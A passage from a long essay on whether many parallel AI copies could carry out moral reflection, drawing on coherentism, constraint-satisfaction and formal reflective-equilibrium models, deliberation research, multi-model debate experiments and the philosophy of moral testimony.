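It is harder to say which other judgments qualify. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people object to pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, but not to diverting a trolley towards him, because human emotions evolved when all violence was at close range. Whether Singer is right depends on psychology and evolutionary history, so a copy that considered only the judgment itself could not find out. Levine also points out in *Selim Berker on moral coherence* that foundationalists still think many beliefs get their justification from their connections to others. Foundationalism would therefore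 let copies settle only some beliefs alone.

A more useful reply is that most beliefs have little to do with one another. The woman's view of boiling shrimps depends heavily on whether they feel pain, but hardly at all on whether a government may conscript soldiers. In *A different take on coherence in ethics*, Levine pictures a person's moral beliefs as a network and treats foundationalism as a matter of degree, where a belief is more foundational if it supports many others and gets little support from them.

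Suppose a person has 1,000 moral beliefs, each strongly linked to ten others. A copy that checks one belief then has to read ten others instead of 999. But each of those ten is linked to nine more, and each of those to another nine, so up to 910 other beliefs lie within three links of the first. Sparse links greatly reduce what a copy has to read at one time, but a change in a distant belief can still eventually affect the one it is checking.

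Jonathan Dancy's holism of reasons sounds similar to coherentism, but it is about how reasons combine within a case, while coherentism is about how beliefs support one another. Dancy holds that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against the act, in another, as enjoyment seemed to do with the nurse and the guard.

Someone can accept either view without the other. A foundationalist could agree with Dancy and think that anyone who knows all the facts can simply see that the guard is acting cruelly. A utilitarian could reach her theory through reflective equilibrium and hold, against Dancy, that pain always counts against an act. Dancy's holism requires a copy to see the whole case, but it doesn't require the copy to see the rest of a person's moral outlook. If Dancy is right and coherentism is wrong, a million copies could judge a million whole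 cases independently.

### Copies that revise in rounds

Even if coherentism is right, a copy with a partial view may still be able to take account of the rest, because other copies can tell it what they have concluded. We can see how this would work from a definition of coherence in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997).

Each pair of beliefs may have a positive constraint, a negative constraint or none. A person satisfies a positive constraint by accepting both beliefs or rejecting both, and a negative one by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight. The most coherent position is the division into accepted and rejected beliefs that maximizes W, the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

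Finding the most coherent position is hard even for a reasoner who can see all the beliefs at once. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to accept or reject 100 beliefs. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can always solve it unless P = NP. The argument against splitting therefore relies on too strict a standard for the copies. If knowing that a belief is justified required finding the most coherent position, a single reasoner would usually fail too.

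Good approximations are much easier to find. One method represents each belief by a unit in a simple neural network. The unit's activation a ranges from −1 (full rejection) to 1 (full acceptance), and all the units update at once. A unit adds up its neighbours' activations, multiplying each by the weight of the link, to get its net input. Its new activation is

a(1 − d) + net × (1 − a) if net is positive

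a(1 − d) + net × (a + 1) otherwise

where d is a small rate of decay, such as 0.05.

The example below uses a simpler rule, in which a belief is either accepted or rejected. The woman has just read some evidence that shrimps feel pain. Five copies of an AI model each evaluate one of her beliefs. In each round, a copy starts with the support its belief has on its own. For each linked belief, it adds the link's weight if she accepted that belief at the end of the previous round and subtracts the weight if she rejected it. If the total is positive, she accepts the copy's belief.

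| Belief | Own support | Links | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Boiling a dog alive is wrong | 4 | B: +3 | Yes | Yes (+1) | Yes (+7) | Yes (+7) |
| B. Causing an animal severe pain for a trivial benefit is wrong | 0 | A: +3, D: −2 | No | Yes (+1) | Yes (+1) | Yes (+5) |
| C. Shrimps can feel severe pain | 3 | D: −2 | No | Yes (+1) | Yes (+1) | Yes (+5) |
| D. Boiling shrimps alive for their taste is fine | 2 | B: −2, C: −2, E: +1 | Yes | Yes (+7) | No (−1) | No (−1) |
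| E. Shrimp farms need no rules on slaughter | 0 | D: +1 | Yes | Yes (+1) | Yes (+1) | No (−1) |

In round 1, she accepts the principle and the evidence about pain. In round 2, the copy responsible for D learns of both changes, and she gives up the view that boiling shrimps is fine. She revises E in response in round 3, and a fourth round would change nothing. If each belief's own support counts as a constraint, the satisfied weight rises from 11 out of 17 to 13 after round 1, 14 after round 2 and 15 after round 3. No other combination of the five beliefs scores higher.

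No copy saw all five beliefs. The copy responsible for E received no information about dogs or pain, but its answer fits with the others. If the copies had worked independently and combined their answers after one round, the woman would have accepted all five beliefs, although B, C and D contradict one another if a better taste is a trivial benefit.

Under holism, reasoners can therefore work in parallel but not independently. The serial time is the number of rounds, which extra copies can't reduce because changes in B and C have to reach D before they can affect E.

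### How many rounds it takes

Thagard and Verbeurgt report that their networks needed surprisingly few rounds to settle. ECHO, a program that evaluates scientific theories and legal arguments, always settled in fewer than 200 rounds, even with more than 150 propositions. So did ARCS, a program that finds analogies, even with over 400 units and 10,000 links. Larger networks took hardly any longer than smaller ones. If AI copies needed an hour to reconsider their beliefs in each round, 200 rounds would take just over eight days.

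A network may never settle. Suppose a man thinks killing cows for food is wrong and killing pigs for food is fine. One copy revises the view on cows and another revises the view on pigs, and both give great weight to treating the cases alike. If they revise at the same time, the first decides that killing cows is fine, to match the old view on pigs, and the second decides that killing pigs is wrong, to match the old view on cows. The two views swap again in every later round.

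Thagard and Verbeurgt cite John Hopfield's proof that a network with symmetrical links always settles if its units update one at a time. But updating one at a time gives up the benefit of working in parallel. If copies that update in parallel get stuck in a loop, letting each copy change its view only slightly, or having a random half sit out each round, would often break the loop.

A network can also settle on a position that no small change would improve but that is not the best overall. An operator could start many networks from different positions and keep the most coherent result. Another method, semidefinite programming, guarantees a position with at least 87.8% of the greatest possible weight. The missing weight can still matter a lot, as the shrimp example shows. After round 2, the woman thought that boiling shrimps was wrong but that farms needed no rules about it, and this position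 already had 14 of the 15 points she could reach, or 93%.

Thagard and Verbeurgt's constraints also connect only two beliefs at a time, and Thagard and Verbeurgt say that conflicts among three or more are computationally very difficult. The shrimp example contains one such conflict, and the method handled it correctly because the weights happened to require both B and C to overturn D. Arrhenius's five conditions in population ethics would be much harder to represent with pairs.

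The links run in both directions, which creates a problem for wide reflective equilibrium. In the table, the woman's view that boiling shrimps is fine counts against the claim that they feel pain. Daniels would object, because a scientific claim should not depend on the moral judgment it helps to test. Wide equilibrium therefore calls for some independent work. An operator could give the evidence about pain to a copy that doesn't know her views on boiling.

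### Where the links and starting weights come from

Language models can estimate how well pairs of beliefs fit together. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025), a model extracted 12 propositions from the Melian Dialogue, Thucydides' account of Athens demanding the surrender of the small island of Melos. Another model judged which propositions were consistent with each other, and Huntsman took the median of 30 attempts. A separate program then found the most coherent division of the propositions. Many copies of a model could judge different pairs at the same time.

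The program mostly separated the Athenians' claims from the Melians', but it could not determine which side to accept, because swapping the accepted and rejected groups does not change how well any constraint between two beliefs is satisfied. Huntsman says a user has to break the tie unless some propositions have priority for another reason.

Observations can have that priority in science, but Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that it is less obvious what could have it in ethics. In the shrimp example, the woman's confidence in her judgments largely had that priority, and critics of reflective equilibrium attack this reliance on confidence. Richard Brandt argued that holding a moral belief strongly does not make it credible. Defenders reply that the process of reflection adds credibility, but a million copies of an AI would still begin with whatever confidence people or training had given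 them.

### A formal model of the back-and-forth

Thagard and Verbeurgt treat principles and judgments alike. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, keep them separate, as Rawls did. In their model, a person has a set of commitments (the claims she accepts) and a theory made up of one or more principles. She tries to maximise

Z = αₐA + αₛS + α_f F

where the three weights add up to 1. A, for account, measures how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. S, for systematicity, is higher when a few principles imply many claims. F, for faithfulness, falls as she abandons the commitments she started with.

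She revises the two parts in turn. First she picks the theory that scores highest given her commitments, then the commitments that score highest given that theory, and so on. The score never falls and the number of possible positions is finite, so the process always ends.

In one example, the person starts with five judgments. Two incompatible principles are available, each of which implies three of the judgments, contradicts a fourth and has no bearing on the fifth. She goes through six steps:

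1. She adopts one of the principles and adds the fifth judgment to her theory as a second principle.
2. She reverses the judgment that her theory contradicts.
3. Her theory and commitments now fit well enough that simplicity matters more, so she drops the second principle.
4. She gives up the fifth judgment as well.
5. She reconsiders her theory and leaves it unchanged.
6. She reconsiders her commitments and leaves them unchanged.

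The two principles score equally well at the start, so a random choice decides which one she ends up believing. Three other sets of starting judgments, one of them inconsistent, all led to the same final position. Across 500 random sets of starting commitments, 95% of the runs ended at a position with the highest possible score. When Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights instead, 88% did.

The process takes few steps because each step compares many sets of commitments. The person can accept, reject or leave open each claim, so with seven claims she compares up to 2,187 sets in one step. A technical report from the same research project, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tests this version against one in which she revises one claim at a time. According to its *Summary*, a reconstruction of Judith Thomson's article "The Trolley Problem" contains 25 claims. Each revision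 of the commitments would then require comparing about 850 billion sets. A million copies could share that work, comparing about 850,000 sets each. Someone who changed one claim at a time would have only 50 possible changes to compare at each step.

In the simulations reported in *General Ensemble Properties*, simulated reasoners who could revise all their commitments at once often did so only once. As the number of claims grew, those who revised one claim at a time needed more steps and became less likely to reach the best position. Breadth can therefore replace some depth, as it could when copies halved a long path, but the computation required again grows exponentially. The simulations covered only six to nine claims and their negations, and the report warns against extending the results to longer lists.

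### Different equilibria from different starting points

Many copies could also go through the whole process separately, but they might not agree at the end. In 58% of the setups in the technical report, more than one position had the highest possible score. The less weight the model gave to faithfulness, the further apart those positions were. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model, of a whole community. Every member reached an equilibrium, but getting the community to converge on a small number of equilibria was surprisingly difficult.

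The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should look for the point where they diverged and ask who made the better choice there. AI copies that keep written records could do this for thousands of pairs at once. The comparison might reveal a mistake or show that both choices were reasonable.

Running many copies can also show which moral conclusions depend on the order in which cases are considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which this order affected professional philosophers' judgments despite their expertise. A single reasoner can consider the cases for the first time in only one order, but a thousand copies could each start with a different order, and their conclusions could then be compared.

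All these models fix the list of claims in advance, whereas wide reflective equilibrium keeps adding to it. For example, an objection to utilitarianism leads someone to propose a new version, which then draws new objections and leads to further versions. Many copies can look for objections at the same time, but they can't object to a version that nobody has proposed yet. The figure of 200 rounds therefore indicates how quickly a given set of beliefs might settle, but not how long people would keep forming new ones.

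### The kind of reflection people would endorse

A coherent position may still be one no thoughtful person would accept. If the woman's own support for D had been 5 instead of 2, the copies would have stopped after the first round with all five beliefs accepted. By Thagard and Verbeurgt's measure, this would have been her most coherent position, despite the contradiction. She would probably have noticed the contradiction and reconsidered how sure she was about D. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes optimisation, which looks for the best solution to an objective already specified, from reflective equilibrium, which involves revising the principles and judgments themselves.

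Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection (*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, 2026). Philosophers typically look for an equilibrium between intuitions and principles, but Carlsmith doesn't include this in the definition. One reader welcomed that, and cited Singer among the critics who think moral justification needs foundations.

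Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral ideas to this case, but people may still care that an AI model extends them the way they would. They may also be unable to say what that way is, which in terms of the shrimp example means they would have to supply weights they don't know.

Carlsmith expects that sufficiently advanced AI will be able to do human-like philosophy, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do it. Dividing the work among copies doesn't remove this worry, since they may all share the same bias.

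Carlsmith suggests letting AI models reflect on their ethical views in a contained setting and observing what happens. Researchers could use such experiments to test whether separate copies of a model reach the same position, and how many rounds of exchange they need before their views stop changing.

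## Exchanging arguments between parallel reasoners

The copies that adjusted the woman's beliefs about shrimps told one another only which beliefs she now accepted. They could also have explained why she accepted them. A copy that receives another's argument can look for a flaw in it or use it to improve its own, so the group may reach a view that no member would have reached alone.

Each round of exchange adds a layer of serial depth, however many copies take part. Suppose one of a million copies thinks of a decisive argument, and each copy sends its work to ten others every round. The argument needs at least six rounds to reach every copy, because the number of copies that know it can grow at most elevenfold per round. If the copies form a ring and read only their two neighbours' work, it needs 500,000 rounds, or 57 years if each round takes an hour.

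### What discussion adds to a vote

Suppose 100 copies of an AI model must decide whether doctors should respect a patient's written refusal of treatment. One copy has information that she signed it on Tuesday evening. Another has her drug chart, which shows that a nurse gave her a heavy sedative that evening. Neither fact alone casts doubt on the refusal, so all 100 copies vote to respect it. If those two copies share this information, the group can infer that she may not have understood what she signed.

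In *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann list this neglect of complementary evidence among three failures of voting that discussion can reduce. Voting also counts widely shared evidence too many times, as when 98 copies rely on the same news report, and it gives every vote the same weight, even if one judge has much better evidence than the rest.

Their jury theorems suggest that discussion generally helps, with four exceptions. In each exception, discussion makes the group give even more weight to widespread evidence. Something like this could happen if one copy circulates a misleading argument while the others keep their own evidence to themselves. That argument would then influence all 100 votes. More exchange spreads good arguments, but it can also make judges' errors more correlated, so a later vote corrects fewer of them.

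### Small groups in a large crowd

One way to limit this problem is to let people talk only in small groups. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tried this with an audience of 5,180 people, who estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then had a minute to agree on an answer in groups of five, then answered alone again.

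The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. People barely improved on questions they hadn't discussed, so a second chance to answer didn't explain this. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but increased the differences between groups. As a result, five people from five different groups were, on average, more accurate after discussion than the whole audience had been before it.

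A follow-up examined what the groups were doing. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, told some groups of four to combine their initial guesses and others to break the problem into parts. To estimate the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk, for example, a group might guess how many floors a building of that height would have and how many steps each floor would need. Groups that broke up the problem made modestly smaller errors. People who used this method alone improved less than those who used it together.

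An operator could copy this design by running 200 separate groups of five instead of one discussion among 1,000 copies. However, the experiments used questions with known numerical answers, so people could tell that discussion had helped.

### Slower communities that learn more

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models to study how much scientists should communicate. Suppose doctors know that an old drug cures half of patients but don't yet know that a new one cures 51%. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better and shares her results with the colleagues she is connected to. A doctor who gives the new drug to 100 patients has about a 38% chance of seeing fewer than 50 recover. If everyone hears about a few such unlucky trials, they may all return to the old drug, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

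In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman found that sparsely connected communities took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better option, because some members hadn't heard the discouraging results about it and kept testing it. A later paper gave the example of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman also found that stubborn members can preserve diversity in a well-connected community, but combining stubbornness with sparse communication can delay agreement too long.

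Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that more communication does harm mainly when learning is hard, because there are few researchers, little data in each round or only a tiny difference between the options. When the problem is easier, more communication does little harm and saves time. A million AI copies are a large community, but they may learn like a small one if they share most of their evidence.

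Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (*Copy or collaborate?*, 2025) found in a model that sparse networks do better when members copy one another's solutions, while dense networks do better when members work on solutions together. This suggests that parallel copies of an AI should be slow to share verdicts but could share unfinished arguments more freely.

Applying any of these models to ethics requires caution. Centola (2022) notes in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* that research on collective problem-solving generally assumes that a best answer exists and that people tend to adopt better solutions from their peers. Moral reasoners have no results to share like the recoveries Zollman's doctors eventually see, but they can abandon a promising idea too early in much the same way. If every copy hears an objection to a new theory on the first day, none may develop the version that answers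 it.

### People discussing moral questions

Studies of moral discussion can measure whether people agree, but not whether they have become more correct. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another to rate controversial actions, including abortion after 20 weeks, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). Groups of three participants then had up to two minutes to agree on a rating.

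Groups agreed more often when the person with the middle rating was confident and those at the extremes were not. The middle person also had the most influence on the shared rating. The group's average rating became less extreme after 42.5% of the discussions and more extreme after 41.1%.

The middle member's influence helps explain why both happened. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but the middle person is at 9 and will probably pull the group upwards. If they start at 0, 1 and 10, the middle person will probably pull the group downwards. The two groups could discuss the same case, hear the same arguments and still move in opposite directions because their members started from different positions.

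More time to deliberate doesn't necessarily produce agreement. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* describes 15 New Zealanders who heard experts from both sides and deliberated over four days. Their views became firmer and more polarised. Some who had been uncertain or supportive became strongly opposed, while others became strongly supportive. The jurors may have disagreed more because they understood the question better, which would look like a failure if the deliberation were judged by consensus.

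### Models discussing moral dilemmas

Discussion can also change the verdicts of identical AI copies. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable harmful acts were, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment.

In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, all six models became more willing to accept the harm in a group, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. The odds of a more accepting rating were about 1.8 times those for a copy judging alone. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. Human groups show a similar shift, but its cause in the models is unclear and seems to differ between models.

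An operator who polled 1,000 copies separately could therefore get different moral advice from one who let them talk first. Running more groups would not average out the difference, because the shift went the same way in every model. The experiment also does not show which advice is better. A utilitarian might think the copies had overcome squeamishness, while a Kantian might think they had persuaded one another to endorse murder.

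*Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used more ordinary cases, 1,000 dilemmas that had divided readers of Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. In one, a woman was annoyed that her partner had accepted the family's thanks for a dinner the couple had paid for from their joint account. Two different models each gave a verdict. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and could revise its verdict, for up to four rounds.

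| Pair | Agreed at once | Dilemmas in which each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT and Gemini reached agreement after the first round in 290 cases. GPT changed its verdict only six times in the whole experiment with Gemini, so at least 284 of those agreements were on GPT's first answer. But when the models spoke in turn, GPT's and Gemini's verdicts depended strongly on which model had spoken before them. GPT seems to have been hard to sway once it had given a verdict and much easier to influence beforehand. Someone who wants independent judgments should therefore collect every model's first verdict before showing any model the others' verdicts.

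A revision rate also counts verdicts changed for good and bad reasons alike. A model might change its verdict to account for an apology it had overlooked, or only because the other model repeated itself. Researchers could separate these cases by checking whether the new explanation contains a relevant fact or argument that the old one lacked, and whether the verdict stays the same when the speaking order changes.

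Records of a discussion can show such influences directly. *Press Replay on Ethics*, from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, describes an experiment in which six AI personas debated who should get ventilators in a pandemic. The experimenter then replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal adviser. Both panels chose the same policy by four votes to two, but with different supporters. The intensive-care nurse persona switched to the winning side after the legal adviser warned that taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another might be unlawful. The vote tallies alone would not have shown these differences, though some of them could be due to chance because there were only two runs.

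### When debate does worse than voting

On questions with known answers, researchers can test whether discussion improves on a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, seven sets of questions. A single copy averaged 72.1% accuracy, and a majority vote of the initial answers reached 76.9%. When every copy read all the others' answers and reconsidered, the vote scored 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. With a larger model, the best debates only matched voting.

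Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a copy gives the right answer a weight of 6 and a wrong answer a weight of 4, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It receives five answers from copies that are also right 60% of the time, and adds 1 to the weight of each answer it receives. On average, this adds 3 to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one, giving weights of 9 and 6, which still mean a 60% chance of being right. A particular group may become more or less accurate, but the process is what mathematicians call a martingale, in which the expected accuracy of each copy stays the same from round to round.

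The theorem applies to copies that count answers and ignore reasons. If sound arguments persuade more often than unsound ones, discussion should improve accuracy on average. The copies in the experiment could read one another's reasoning, but their average accuracy stayed roughly flat, so sound arguments apparently had little advantage. When the researchers prevented copies from abandoning a right answer, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%, but this intervention requires someone who already knows the answer.

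Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, separated debate from discussion. Two AI debaters first argued opposite sides of a little-known question about science or technology, and then a group of judges discussed what they had read. Reading the debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Discussing it with other people afterwards brought no further improvement. Votes weighted by confidence were the most accurate, at 65.3%.

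When some AI judges were given a true belief about the topic and others a false one, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from several models, but did not help panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the single-model panels, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Requiring three copies of Claude to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

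Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) also found in *SLMJury* that debate made small models worse at judging whether answers were correct, in every arrangement they tested. Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by late 2026 standards, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a sound argument. But if conformity can suppress a correct answer about supersonic aircraft, it could also suppress an unpopular moral argument.

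### Auditing the point of disagreement

Copies can also work separately and have another reasoner compare their arguments. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a program that merges the steps on which several chains of thought agree and finds where the chains diverge. A model called the auditor then compares the next few steps of each branch and chooses the better-supported one.

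Directing an auditor to the points where the copies disagreed beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average across four tests. When the majority was wrong but at least one copy was right, the auditor recovered the right answer 65% of the time on school mathematics and 82% on competition problems. Asking a model to judge the complete solutions was generally no better than voting, so much of the benefit seems to have come from focusing the auditor on the disagreement.

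Yang and colleagues trained their auditor on problems with known answers, which contested moral questions don't have. However, finding where two arguments diverge doesn't require knowing which one is right. Suppose 600 copies oppose compulsory organ donation and 400 support it. In their essays, both sides might agree about how many lives the policy would save and that breaking promises to the dying is wrong, but disagree about whether it is less wrong when the dead person has no surviving family. If that is their only disagreement, people could put the question to new copies that had not seen the discussion, and examine the best arguments on each side themselves.

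## Understanding and changes of value that cannot be handed over

A person could read the best argument on each side of the organ-donation dispute in ten minutes, even if the copies who wrote them had been thinking for a month. Philosophers who study moral testimony, the practice of telling people what is right or wrong, have reasons to think that readers usually learn less than the reasoners who worked the arguments out. If readers learned just as much, one reasoner could do the long thinking and everybody else could read the result.

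### Hills's six abilities

Suppose a man's friend tells him that boiling shrimps alive is wrong, and he believes her because she is usually right about such things. He may now know that it is wrong. The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, distinguishes this from understanding why. If the reason is that boiling causes severe pain for a trivial benefit, he understands it only if he judges that this is the reason and, in the right circumstances, can do six things:

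1. Follow the explanation when someone else gives it.
2. Give the explanation in his own words.
3. Conclude that boiling shrimps is wrong when he learns how much it hurts them and how little anyone gains.
4. Reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as boiling crabs, from similar facts.
5. Supply the right reason when someone tells him only that boiling shrimps is wrong.
6. Supply the right reason when someone tells him only that a similar act is wrong.

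His friend's remark gave him none of these abilities. Hills thinks moral understanding is more like knowing how to swim than knowing a fact, so people usually have to develop it through practice.

She values it partly because people who have it can do the right thing for the right reasons. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because somebody told him to, he acts rightly but, in her view, without moral worth. People who understand can also judge new cases. This second benefit matters more to a long reflection, because the reflection's results would have to guide decisions nobody can foresee.

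### Teaching, and acting without understanding

Sometimes a single remark does convey understanding. Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* gives the example of Sascha, who thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures because their lives matter more than his pleasure. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him that they are really smart. He immediately understands why he shouldn't eat them, because he already had the reasons and lacked only one fact. Those same reasons would be too remote to help him understand why he ought to adopt a pet instead of buying one from a breeder.

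If Boyd is right, what a message conveys depends on how much the recipient already understands. Two AI copies that separated an hour ago share nearly everything, so one line may be enough. A reasoner that has thought for a year may have to lead the others through several intermediate ideas in order, which takes serial time. But explaining them should take much less time than the original thinking. Mathematicians needed centuries to develop calculus, but students learn it in a year or two because they don't have to repeat the failed attempts.

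In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) accepts that teaching can do more than pass on verdicts. She separates transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. Jones and Schroeter (2014) discuss a related objection by Tobias Steinig that a speaker who passes on reasons is arguing or instructing, and no longer giving testimony. Whatever the exchange is called, parallel reasoners have to find time for it, because instruction may take weeks, whereas reading a verdict takes a second.

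Other philosophers doubt that understanding is so different from knowledge. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that understanding involves the same kind of abilities as ordinary knowledge. On these views, a full enough report might give a reader understanding. But Hills points out that even philosophers who count know-how as knowledge of facts agree that know-how is hard to pass on by telling.

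A person may also be able to act well without understanding. Boyd retells a case of Sliwa's in which a man, Sam, sees a child drowning in a lake but doesn't want to ruin his expensive new suit. He phones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. The child lives, even though something is wrong with Sam. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly argues that depending on reliable moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that chatbot advice influences people even when it comes without reasons, but whether they should accept an AI's verdict is a separate question.

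People might need only the right answer for a single irreversible decision, such as whether to send settlers to other stars this century. But the settlers would later face choices that nobody on Earth had asked about, and they would need either understanding or a way to keep asking questions.

### What reaches the top of a tree

In the organ-donation example, a copy told Hugh that a government can wrong someone by using her body after her death, though less seriously than if she were alive. That was enough for his decision. Suppose he must next decide whether doctors may take a kidney from a patient who refused to donate and will never regain consciousness. If the copy thought the wrong was less serious because the dead feel nothing, then it is also less serious for this patient. If the copy thought a person's wishes lose some force when she dies, that reason doesn't apply, because the patient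 is still alive. Hugh knows the verdict but not the reason for it, so he lacks Hills's fourth ability and can't tell whether the wrong is less serious in this case too.

Hugh could ask his copies to send their reasons too, but those reasons rest on answers from copies further down. If each copy asks two questions and writes one page of reasons, the complete explanation from a ten-level tree is 1,023 pages long. With 20 levels, it is over a million pages. He could follow any one line of reasons to the bottom in 20 pages and understand that part of the answer, if he knew which line to follow.

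He could also run the tree again on the new case. It would then do what his own understanding would have done, but only if he noticed that the patient's case needed a fresh answer. Copies that last a day have little time to develop the ability themselves.

### What a long line of thought can leave to others

Suppose an AI reasoner spends a month on what people owe to digital minds. Its conclusions might fit on a page, but it could also leave notes on its reasons and failed attempts. In mathematics, short notes can convey a lot of information, as they did for the model that kept only its last 4,000 tokens. A half-formed moral idea may need much more text, because its author can't yet say which parts matter.

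The reasoner could also write up 500 cases, with a verdict and a reason for each. Another copy could judge the cases before seeing these answers, then compare its own with them. This would give it some of the practice that Hills thinks understanding requires, and a thousand copies could do it at the same time.

New concepts can be especially easy to pass on. In 1975 activists at Cornell University began using the term "sexual harassment", and women who had put up with such treatment for years could then describe it in two words. But a person can learn a word without learning to apply it well. Hills quotes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and recognises blatant cases. When women explain a subtler case to him, he sometimes sees their point, but he is bad at recognising the next such case himself.

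An operator could measure how much a reasoner's written materials convey by giving the same 100 new cases to the reasoner and to a copy that has only read those materials. If their verdicts differ more often than those of two runs of the original reasoner, the materials have left something out. The test would work whether or not understanding is a kind of knowledge, but it couldn't show which verdicts were right.

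Unlike people, AI reasoners can also pass on their entire state. In an ordinary transformer, the internal state depends only on the model's weights and the text it has processed. An operator who gives a copy the same text therefore gives it the same state, with whatever abilities the original had at that moment. Hills's argument is about what one reasoner can pass on by telling another, so it doesn't apply to copying a state.

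After a month of thought, however, a model like Claude Fable 5.2 would have dropped nearly all its earlier text or reduced it to notes. A company could preserve more by training the model on its earlier reasoning, which changes the stored numbers, and then copying the result. Such training is more like practising a skill than reading about it. The small model that learned to find longer routes between towns improved in this way, but its researchers could tell which attempts had succeeded. In ethics, someone would have to decide which reasoning was good enough to train on.

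### Preparing one reasoner and then copying it

These possibilities allow a mixed procedure in which one reasoner thinks for a long time and an operator then copies it many times. Suppose there are 10,000 questions about digital minds, and a reasoner can answer each in an hour, but only after spending 720 hours (30 days) on the subject.

| Procedure | Time until the last answer | Total thinking |
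|---|---|---|
| One reasoner prepares and answers everything | 10,720 hours (about 15 months) | 10,720 hours |
| 10,000 reasoners prepare separately | 721 hours (30 days) | 7.2 million hours |
| One reasoner prepares, then 10,000 copies answer | 721 hours (30 days) | 10,720 hours |

The third procedure is as fast as the second and needs no more thinking than the first. The preparation still takes a month, however many copies follow. But if the operator has kept the prepared state, a question that arrives a year later takes only an hour. AI companies already do something similar when they train a model once, over weeks or months, and then run huge numbers of copies.

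An operator can turn one reasoner into 10,000, but has no equally dependable way to turn 10,000 back into one. If each copy learns something from its own question, the others can learn it only by reading about it. Engineers sometimes average the numerical weights of models trained separately from the same starting point, and the result can combine some of the models' skills. But this does not come close to producing a single reasoner that has thought through all 10,000 questions and seen how they bear on one another.

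### Every copy inherits the same mistakes

If the prepared reasoner adopts a mistaken principle on day three, all 10,000 copies start with it. They may apply it carefully, agree with one another, and give people no sign that anything is wrong.

Suppose the chance of such a mistake is 20%. If five reasoners prepared independently, a majority would be free of it about 94% of the time. This would add 120 days of thinking but no waiting, since all five can prepare during the same month. An operator could also prepare one reasoner for ten days, make five copies, and let each continue separately for the other 20. That takes 110 days of thinking instead of 150, but all five would share any mistake from the first ten days.

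As with voting, different models are a better safeguard against error than five runs of the same one. But an operator can't load one model's state into a model with a different design, so the two would have to teach each other through notes and cases. The reasoners that can copy their full state to one another are therefore also the most likely to make the same errors.

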